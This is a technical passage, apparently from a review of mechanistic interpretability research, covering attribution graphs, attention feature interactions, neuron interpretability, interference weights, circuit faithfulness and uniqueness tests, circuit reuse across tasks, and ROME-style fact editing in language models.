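Here $\hat y^{\,\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$. Using a cross-layer transcoder shortens the explanations. With a separate transcoder per layer, a prompt about Copenhagen produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in the first layer. Average path length from input to output fell from 3.7 to 2.3. However, the chain might be part of how the model works. In this example, Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforced each other across layers,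 which the shorter graph doesn't show.

### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues first replaced every MLP layer of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million features. The result chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. (They used prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.) For each prompt they study, they therefore build a more exact version, called a local replacement model, and draw its attribution graph:

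1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its attention patterns and normalisation scales, which stay fixed from then on.
2. Compute the active features and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output. The local replacement model now reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly.
3. Create a node for each active feature at each token, each token's embedding, each error term and each likely next token.
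4. Draw an edge from node $s$ to node $t$ with the value $A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$. The weight $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the direct paths between them, through the residual stream and the OV circuits of attention heads.
5. Remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
6. Label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes".

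Because the attention patterns and normalisation scales are fixed, the input to each feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

Step 5 has to count indirect influence too. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and divide them so that those entering each node sum to one. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, the influence along paths of every length is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I-N)^{-1} - I$$

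Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Dallas" supplies 0.6 of the input to "Texas", "Texas" supplies 0.5 of the input to "Austin", and "Dallas" also supplies 0.1 of the input to "Austin" directly. The total influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" is then 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4. Pruning by influence typically removes nine tenths of the nodes while reducing the explained share of the behaviour by 20%.

### From Dallas to Austin

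A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could do this by finding the state first and then its capital, or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph shows both a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. Separately, "capital" features activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. "Texas" and "say a capital" then both activate "say Austin", which raises the answer's logit. The shortcut operates alongside this route and bypasses "Texas".

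The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph against the original model. They inhibited groups of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual activation.

| Change in the original model | Effect on other features | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" fall, "say a capital" hardly changes | other state capitals |
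| Inhibit "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" fall, "Texas" hardly changes | – |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | – | words that aren't capitals |
| Inhibit "Texas" and activate "California" | – | Sacramento |

The California features came from the graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Features for places that aren't US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly to change the answer. The feature swap is the best evidence for an intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce Sacramento. Zahedi and colleagues' patching experiments on Gemma also redirected the answer by changing the state, and they support the same conclusion without relying on a transcoder.

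Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output, because the effects on other features are weaker evidence. Each intervention holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer match the graph automatically.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. One reason is that the local replacement model matches the original exactly only when no activations are altered. When Ameisen and colleagues altered the same activation in both models, the effects were similar one layer later (cosine similarity about 0.8), but the differences grew over later layers. The graph's influence scores still predicted fairly well how much removing one feature would affect another (rank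 correlation 0.72).

Error terms are a second problem, because they feed into features but have no explanation. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what triggered the refusal.

A graph also omits inactive features, even though they can matter. Haiku has "can't answer" features, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing why those features are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

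Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders split concepts more finely, so the researchers have to group features by hand, and the groups can differ from prompt to prompt.

The graph's most serious gap is that it takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why. For example, when Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but leaves out the match on "Aunt", which is the essential step in an induction head.

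### Explaining the attention patterns

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. A head's score is a product of the vectors at two positions, so if both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. Up to scaling,

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} f_m(x_i)\,f_n(x_j)\;v_m^{\top} W_{QK}\,v_n + \text{terms with constants and errors}$$

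If a feature at the current token has an activation of 2, a feature at an earlier token has an activation of 3, and the QK circuit gives the pair a weight of 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the attention score between the two tokens. Listing the pairs that add the most shows which combinations of features made the head attend to the earlier token.

Researchers also need to know which heads matter for a given edge. The number of possible paths through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then crosses only one attention layer, and they can calculate each head's share of it. The drawback is that the steps through MLP layers, which were linear with transcoders, become nonlinear.

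For "Aunt Sally", one set of heads moved the information from "Aunt" to "Sally" by matching first names with the titles that precede them. Later heads copied the name, responding to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. This is the two-step induction mechanism, but the heads match on meaning as well as on the exact token. When Kamath and colleagues reversed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", only in the keys of the relevant heads (3–10% of the total), Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and gave common aunts' names instead.

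In another case, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. The researchers found "concordance" heads that attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and "discordance" heads that do so when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer to "No". The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. The researchers had expected Haiku to recall the fruit's colour and compare it with the one in the question.

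The method explains attention scores but not the attention pattern, which also depends on the scores of every other token. It also leaves the error terms in place. Kamath and colleagues found that, on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, heads attended to the option with active "correct answer" features, but error terms prevented them from tracing much of how the model had computed those features.

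*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for features directly in the space that queries and keys share, and calculates how much of each attention score those features leave unexplained. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains an existing model further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. On ten attribution graphs, accounting for 90% of the connections between features took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2.

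### The case that neurons are enough

All these methods assume that neurons are a poor basis for circuits. Arora and colleagues argue that the design of earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are. Marks and colleagues used the term "MLP neurons" for the coordinates of the vector that the layer writes to the residual stream. Unlike the layer's hidden units, these coordinates are not a privileged basis and need not mean anything.

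Arora and colleagues repeated the subject–verb agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, though still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. This remaining difference disappeared when they chose the neurons by relevance patching instead of integrated gradients. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. They also found small groups of neurons for the steps from city to state to capital, and could change the model's answer by altering these groups.

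Neuron circuits have the advantage of needing no second network and having no error terms. But the agreement result shows only that a small number of neurons matter for a few sentence templates. It doesn't show that each of these neurons has a single intelligible function, and a polysemantic neuron could easily belong to such a circuit.

Cammarata makes the stronger claim that most neurons are intelligible. He works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products, and co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper on image circuits. He now thinks the paper misinterpreted its main example of superposition, in which a car detector appeared to spread into several dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. He says no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons.

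His main evidence from vision is a retrained InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. In the retrained version, which had a modified architecture but the same size and training data, he judged 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, smaller networks should pack more unrelated things into each neuron, but he found that their neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general.

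For language models, he explains much of the apparent polysemanticity by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows new branches from old ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job in a given direction (positive or negative), 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that these numbers depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are counted. A 2023 project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

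Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, including Cammarata, support the same position with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each run of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The loss rose by only 2.9%, so most of what neurons contribute comes from their strong activations.

AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Given only the description, a language model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. The comparison passages were random text, which made the test easier than if they had been similar passages that leave the neuron inactive. In a harder test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. Replacing the real values with these predictions recovered 73% of the loss caused by removing the neuron,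 as a share of what any such replacement could recover. This result covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but find that most have one role that matters far more than the others.

Earlier results from Anthropic favour transcoder features over neurons. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two, counting only neuron activations above a threshold, since stronger activations are easier to interpret. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than neurons on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability, with language models rating the last. But those ratings were based on passages, whereas Tigges and colleagues also look at what activates a neuron and how its output affects later neurons. Two passages that look unrelated to a rater may have the same effect in the network. Ameisen and colleagues also say that attribution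 graphs made of neurons can be useful. Goodfire has a commercial interest in neurons being readable, and Anthropic has invested heavily in transcoders, so a comparison on the same model by a third group would be more convincing than either.

### Connections that do nothing useful

Even if each neuron represented only one feature, that would not be enough to identify a circuit, because the connections between parts can also be in superposition. In the example with three features, the dot product of any two directions is −0.5, so each feature appears to inhibit the others even if that inhibition serves no function in the model. Researchers call such connections interference weights.

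In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found such weights in a one-layer transformer trained at Anthropic. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN", but its strongest direct connection from "IN" to a next token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection runs straight from the embedding to the unembedding, without any neurons or learned features, so it shows superposition in the residual stream whichever side is right about neurons. The model has to fit 4,096 tokens into 256 dimensions, so some unrelated tokens inevitably overlap.

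Turner and colleagues measured how much each virtual weight affects the output. If $a$ is the list of amounts that the weight adds to the logits, and $p$ the model's probabilities, its effectiveness is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Adding 2 to a token's logit gives an effectiveness of 0.5 if the token's probability is 0.5, but only 0.0002 if its probability is 0.0001. A large weight can therefore be harmless if other paths have already made the token it promotes very unlikely. A second measure, helpfulness, is the rise in loss when the weight is removed. The connection to "utions" was ineffective and slightly harmful.

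To read the whole model this way, Turner and colleagues replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder and wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1, but still left about 50 million connections in a one-layer model. In a sample of all the weights, nearly half were helpful on average, so discarding interference alone won't make the model readable. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better set of parts would need fewer connections.

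### Training models with few connections

*Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, a LessWrong post, instead builds sparse connections into the replacement model from the start. Two features are then either connected or not, so no one has to choose a threshold afterwards.

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the models' own weights to be zero, in the sparsest case all but about one in a thousand. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream. For simple tasks with two possible completions, they removed every part the task didn't need. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and its neurons have plain meanings, such as the text being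 inside single quotes.

Turner and colleagues summarise Gao and colleagues' result as a trade-off: sparser weights make circuits easier to interpret but the model less capable, and larger models improve the trade-off. Gao and colleagues measured capability by the loss on text prediction. Weight-sparse training also produces a new model instead of explaining an existing one. To address this, Gao and colleagues propose training a sparse model whose internal representations match those of an ordinary one. Such a model would be another kind of replacement model.

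A small, readable circuit may still be wrong. Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori, who found that circuits from weight-sparse models can be unfaithful to what those models compute. Drori therefore warns against judging such models only by how small their circuits are at a given loss.

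## Whether a circuit explains the behaviour, and whether it is the only one

A circuit that reproduces a behaviour is not necessarily how the model produces it. Getting from the first claim to the second takes several premises:

1. The circuit still performs the task when researchers replace the activations of everything outside it.
2. Its score reflects the circuit and not the way they measured it.
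3. The model handles all the task's prompts in the same way.
4. No very different circuit would pass the same tests.
5. The circuit's parts do something particular to this task, not something that every task needs.

Circuit studies routinely check the first premise. The other four have had less attention, and each fails for at least some well-known circuits.

### How the score depends on the measurement

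*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that go into a faithfulness test, including whether to replace whole components or single edges, which values to put in their place, and whether to do this at every token. No two of the seven earlier studies it compares made all the same choices.

They then retested the name circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had obtained their 87% by replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages, except at the token positions where the circuit uses them. Replacing edges matches their claim more closely, but it gave a median score well above 100%. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages lowered the score, as did making the replacements at every token. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one.

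The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 300%, which average 188%. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of gap in the real data. Scores for single prompts also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably where the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

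Different replacements test different tasks, so some of this variation is not error. In the compiled model that calculates the proportion of x's, one edge carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's activation with one from another prompt loses nothing, while replacing it with zero removes the position information. The edge is therefore part of the circuit under zero ablation but not when the replacement comes from another prompt. In the name task, zero ablation also finds the parts that make the model predict a name, while mean ablation finds only the parts that determine which of the two names it predicts.

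The type of ablation also affects how researchers grade automatic circuit searches. Conmy and colleagues ran searches that replaced activations with those from other prompts, but graded them against circuits that are correct for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used reference circuits that matched the ablation, all three search methods they tried recovered the circuits of two compiled models perfectly.

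### Six circuits under formal tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the model are about equally likely to get the higher score. The probability may differ from one half by at most 0.1.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, how well the rest does on a prompt is unrelated to how well the full model does on it.
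- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit matters more than removing an irrelevant edge. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction, small model | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation, small model | fail | fail | pass |
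| Name task, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

The equivalence test is a poor measure of how closely a circuit matches the model. A circuit that always scored 1% below the model would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half would pass. Failing the minimality test is more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the name circuit without making either less faithful. Some of the unneeded edges in the name circuit may be ones that Conmy and colleagues filled in between whole groups of heads.

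Both GPT-2 circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. The GPT-2 circuits contain much of what matters for the task, but also a good deal that is irrelevant to it.

The researchers also found a reason to distrust removal as a measure of a circuit's importance. Replacing activations in only the name circuit or the greater-than circuit with those from altered prompts did more damage than replacing them throughout the model. The effect disappeared when they set the activations to zero instead (zero ablation).

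### One task, several phrasings

A faithful circuit can combine two unrelated mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt lists the items in several boxes and the model must name the item in one of them. They ran EAP-IG, the gradient-based search, on Llama 3.1 8B and kept 5% of the edges.

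| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. Only 28% of its edges belong to both single-task circuits, while 70% belong to just one. Someone who saw only its scores might mistake it for a single mechanism.

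To see whether this happens within a task, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants in up to three models. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it did worse on another variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise.

| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
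|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. A failure to transfer can also be small, though some are large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for prompts about the first item in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. The seven pairs with no transfer in either direction are the best evidence of separate mechanisms, because one-way transfer could also mean that one mechanism includes the other.

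The name circuit has done better in some other tests. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that Nainani and colleagues found that GPT-2 reuses the circuit on variants of the prompt, with some additional input edges. It also advises against assuming that a circuit will be reused, or that it will fail, in a new setting.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by their highest-scoring edges before searching for circuits. For the seven pairs with no transfer, this mostly put the two variants into different groups. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently easier to tell apart than circuits from random groups.

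### Many explanations of a tiny network

Finding out whether an explanation is unique requires checking all the alternatives, which is possible only in very small networks. For *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained such networks on logical functions. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was 1.

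Méloux and colleagues first listed every circuit in the network and found many that computed the function perfectly. Explaining a circuit also requires an interpretation of what its neurons compute. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of its inputs are 1. If activations above 0.5 count as 1, the neuron computes OR, but if the cutoff is 1.5, it computes AND. Méloux and colleagues accepted an interpretation only if it agreed with the network's computation at every step, and they still found several for a given circuit.

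They also worked in the other direction, starting with a candidate algorithm and looking for neurons that match its intermediate steps. They tested a match by changing a step in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking whether the outputs still agreed. They tried only two algorithms on this network, and each matched perfectly in more than one place.

These explanations conflict because they describe the same behaviour at the same level of detail. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether the conflict matters. Any explanation that works may be enough for someone who only wants to predict or control a network, but understanding the network would require stricter criteria.

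### Two circuits for the name task

Chen and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2. They started from Yu and colleagues' search for circuits that work with everything else set to zero. It gives each edge $e$ a trainable number $l_e$, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is roughly the probability of keeping that edge. To find a second circuit, they added a penalty for reusing the edges $R$ of the first:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{size}} + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_o\,\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

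The first three terms favour circuits that do the task, have few edges, and leave the rest of the model unable to do it.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of everything else | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 of their 2,351 combined edges, or 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges. On other grammar and code tasks, pairs of accurate circuits shared between 5% and 11% of their edges. Without the penalty, two runs on the name task that differed only in their random starting point produced circuits that shared 18.5% of their edges.

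Older search methods are unstable too. ACDC returns a different circuit if it visits the heads within a layer in a different order, and EAP returns a different one if the names in the prompts are changed.

The 4.1% figure overstates the difference in two ways. It counts only edges, whereas circuits A and B share 64% of their combined heads and MLP layers. Each circuit uses about 70% of the model's components, so two random selections of that size would share about 54%. The shared edges may also account for much of the circuits' accuracy. In twenty runs with the penalty, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, but those 11 alone reached over 90% accuracy.

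Chen and colleagues reduced this core to a chain of three edges that runs from the embedding to the first MLP layer, then to the values of head 10.7, and then to the logits. The chain alone gives the right name 86.7% of the time. When they removed it from the circuits they had found, the circuits' average accuracy fell to 52.3%, close to chance.

They argue that even this core is dispensable, because separate searches on the two name orders found circuits that don't use it. But fixing the order makes the task easier. If the prompts always have the form "Mary and John … John", the answer is always the name that comes first, so a circuit doesn't have to detect which name appears twice.

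### Why many circuits can pass

In theory, two circuits with no edges in common can produce the same logit difference. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the logit difference, whichever other edges are present. If four edges add 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first and last add up to 5, and so do the middle two. With thousands of edges, such coincidences are unavoidable.

More precisely, let a model have $E$ edges, let a circuit keep $s$ of them, and let no edge change an output by more than $B$. If one checks $D$ outputs across all prompts and ignores differences smaller than $\delta$, two circuits must agree on every output whenever

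$$\binom{E}{s} > \Big(\Big\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta}\Big\rceil + 1\Big)^{D}$$

If the number of possible circuits exceeds the maximum number of distinguishable results, some circuits must give matching results. If it exceeds that maximum by enough, some of these matching circuits must also have few edges in common.

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so it has about $10^{1937}$ possible circuits of 1,000 edges. If each output had 100 distinguishable values, a test that measured one logit difference on each of 1,000 prompts would allow $10^{2000}$ results. That is more than the number of circuits, so the theorem's guarantee would no longer hold. Comparing the probabilities of all 50,257 tokens would allow more results than there are circuits even with a single prompt. The theorem explains why many circuits pass loose tests, but it doesn't show that many must pass strict ones.

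The counting argument also shows only that two circuits agree with each other. Chen and colleagues have to assume separately that either circuit is faithful to the model. And edges are unlikely to add fixed amounts when a circuit leaves out 96% of them.

### Could the search have built them?

Chen and colleagues believe the alternative circuits are active in the ordinary model, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage. A sceptic could reply that the search trains thousands of numbers to get the right answer from a model in which nearly everything else is zero. The search could therefore assemble a route that works there but that the intact model never uses.

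The three-edge chain looks like an example. It cuts off the query and key inputs of head 10.7, so the head should attend equally to every token. McDougall and colleagues found that this head lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the chain probably works by lowering the logit of "John" more. In the intact model, the same head attends mainly to "Mary", the right answer, and lowers its logit.

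There is some evidence that the three edges matter in the intact model. Removing any one of them hardly affected accuracy, but removing any two lowered it from 100% to about 31%. However, cutting one link in a chain should break it as completely as cutting two, so the additional damage must come from the edges' roles in other paths.

The results for circuits A and B also cast doubt on the idea that the model has two independent mechanisms. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to chance. Either B depends on the 96 edges it shares with A, or the rest of the model interferes with B. In both cases, B is not a complete second mechanism that keeps working without A.

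Circuits are more alike when they are trained to meet a stricter target. Chen and colleagues ran edge pruning, replacing removed edges with activations from other prompts instead of zeros, with two training objectives. When the circuit only had to favour the right name, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their edges. When it had to match the model's full output distribution, the least similar pair shared 34%. Much of the variety therefore comes from training circuits only on which of two names is more likely.

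There is good evidence that more than one circuit can pass the usual tests, but much weaker evidence that GPT-2 ordinarily uses several separate mechanisms for the name task. Running the same search on a model with random weights would help show how much of a passing circuit the search can construct when the model has learned nothing.

### Consistent or specific, but not both

Li and Subramani asked whether a circuit recurs across prompts and whether it is specific to one task. They used six tasks (addition, Boolean logic, the name task, questions about colours, and easy and hard science questions) and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters each. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of parts with the highest scores. They defined the task's circuit as the parts that were in this top 10% for at least half the prompts.

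Reuse is the share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is measured by setting the task's own circuit to zero, doing the same with each of the other five tasks' circuits, and comparing the losses in accuracy on new prompts.

| Parts | Search method | Median reuse | Extra loss from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
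| Heads and MLP layers | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole components recur across prompts, but removing another task's circuit harms performance on a task nearly as much as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits recur less across prompts, but removing a task's own circuit does much more harm than removing another task's. The name task is an exception, because removing its neuron circuit didn't reduce accuracy at all. In one Gemma model, circuits of autoencoder features behaved much like neuron circuits.

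In some models, the components lack specificity because the circuits consist mostly of whole MLP layers. These layers made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models. A circuit containing a tenth of Gemma 2 2B's 234 components has about 23, so it includes most of the model's 26 MLP layers. Removing it would probably ruin almost any ability. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP layers and three were attention heads, including one attention sink.

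For most tasks, the components that belonged to one circuit and not another weren't specific to that circuit's task. Removing them harmed other tasks about as much as their own. Addition was an exception, because removing the components found only in its circuit eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

The components in a circuit depend more on the search method than on the task. EAP-IG and relevance patching circuits for the same task share 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks share 56%. If both methods were finding the mechanism for a task, we would expect their circuits for that task to overlap more than one method's circuits for different tasks.

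### Shared heads and shared algorithms

In an earlier study, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) had interpreted overlap between tasks as encouraging. They found that the name circuit also exists in GPT-2 medium, with minor differences. They then traced a second task, in which the model reads a list such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and has to give the colour of the pencil.

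Of the 32 most important heads across the two circuits, 25 (78%) belong to both. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word and late heads copy the answer. Between these stages, the name task uses inhibition heads to steer the copying heads away from the wrong name, while the colour task uses three "content gatherer" heads to steer them towards the right colour. When the researchers stopped the model from gathering this information, accuracy on the colour task fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the same as guessing among three colours.

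Li and Subramani object that such overlap could come from parts that every task needs rather than from a shared algorithm. They found overlapping circuits even for unrelated tasks such as addition and science questions. The objection weakens Merullo and colleagues' 78% figure, but it applies less well to their study than to Li and Subramani's. Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads, so MLP layers could not inflate the overlap. They also point out that the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small shares essentially no heads with the name circuit.

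Merullo and colleagues' intervention is better evidence than a list of shared parts, which would not have been enough to predict the results. In the colour task, the inhibition heads are active but spread their signal over all the colours, including the right one. When the researchers adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the name task, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the copying heads changed as expected from the name circuit.

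## What finding a circuit lets people do

Merullo and colleagues used the name circuit to work out which four heads to adjust, and how, and nearly doubled a model's accuracy on the colour task. Finding the component that carries a behaviour does not guarantee that changing it will change the behaviour, or that everything else will stay the same, though results like this encourage both hopes. Other components may compensate for the change, as backup heads do in GPT-2 small, or the change may work better in a different component. The component may also serve other behaviours, which is why Li and Subramani question methods of editing and safety control that treat circuits as separate modules.

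### Editing a fact

Researchers have examined this hope most closely for facts. After causal tracing pointed to the middle MLP layers, Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a single MLP output matrix so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris, for example. If $W$ is that matrix and the columns of $K$ are the keys (lists of neuron activations) already in use, the edit must map a new key $k_*$ to a new value $v_*$ while disturbing the other outputs as little as possible. The solution is

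$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}, \qquad C = KK^{\top}$$

The edit works in three steps:

1. To get the key, record the neuron activations at the subject's last token and average them over 50 short random openings placed before the subject.
2. To get the value, search for an output vector that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing what it predicts after "The Space Needle is a".
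3. Apply the formula once.

The factor $C^{-1}$ shifts the change towards neurons that other text seldom activates. In a made-up example, a layer has two neurons, $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the key is (1, 1). The edited subject receives the whole correction. A subject that activates only the first, more active neuron receives 0.2 of it, compared with 0.5 if $C$ were left out. A subject that activates only the second neuron receives 0.8, but such subjects are rarer.

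Meng and colleagues tested ROME on a new dataset, CounterFact, with 21,919 false statements to insert. A good edit should carry over to paraphrases without changing the model's answers about similar subjects. In the table of results for GPT-2 XL, the first two columns show how often the model preferred the new answer to the true one, and the last shows how often it still preferred the true answer for similar subjects.

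| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The editing method ROME changed a model's answer for Pierre Curie's field to medicine without changing its answer for the physicist Robert Millikan, whereas two other methods changed both to medicine. But ROME edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is" doesn't change its answer when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark. Volunteers also found the ROME-edited model's text somewhat less fluent than text from a model edited with the more restricted form of fine-tuning.

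### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues found that their edits worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, roughly where the average tracing effect was largest. They took this as confirmation that they had located where the model stores facts.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the match holds for individual facts. For 652 facts that GPT-J knows, they measured the tracing effect of the MLP outputs around a given layer. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at that layer and scored the edit by

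$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

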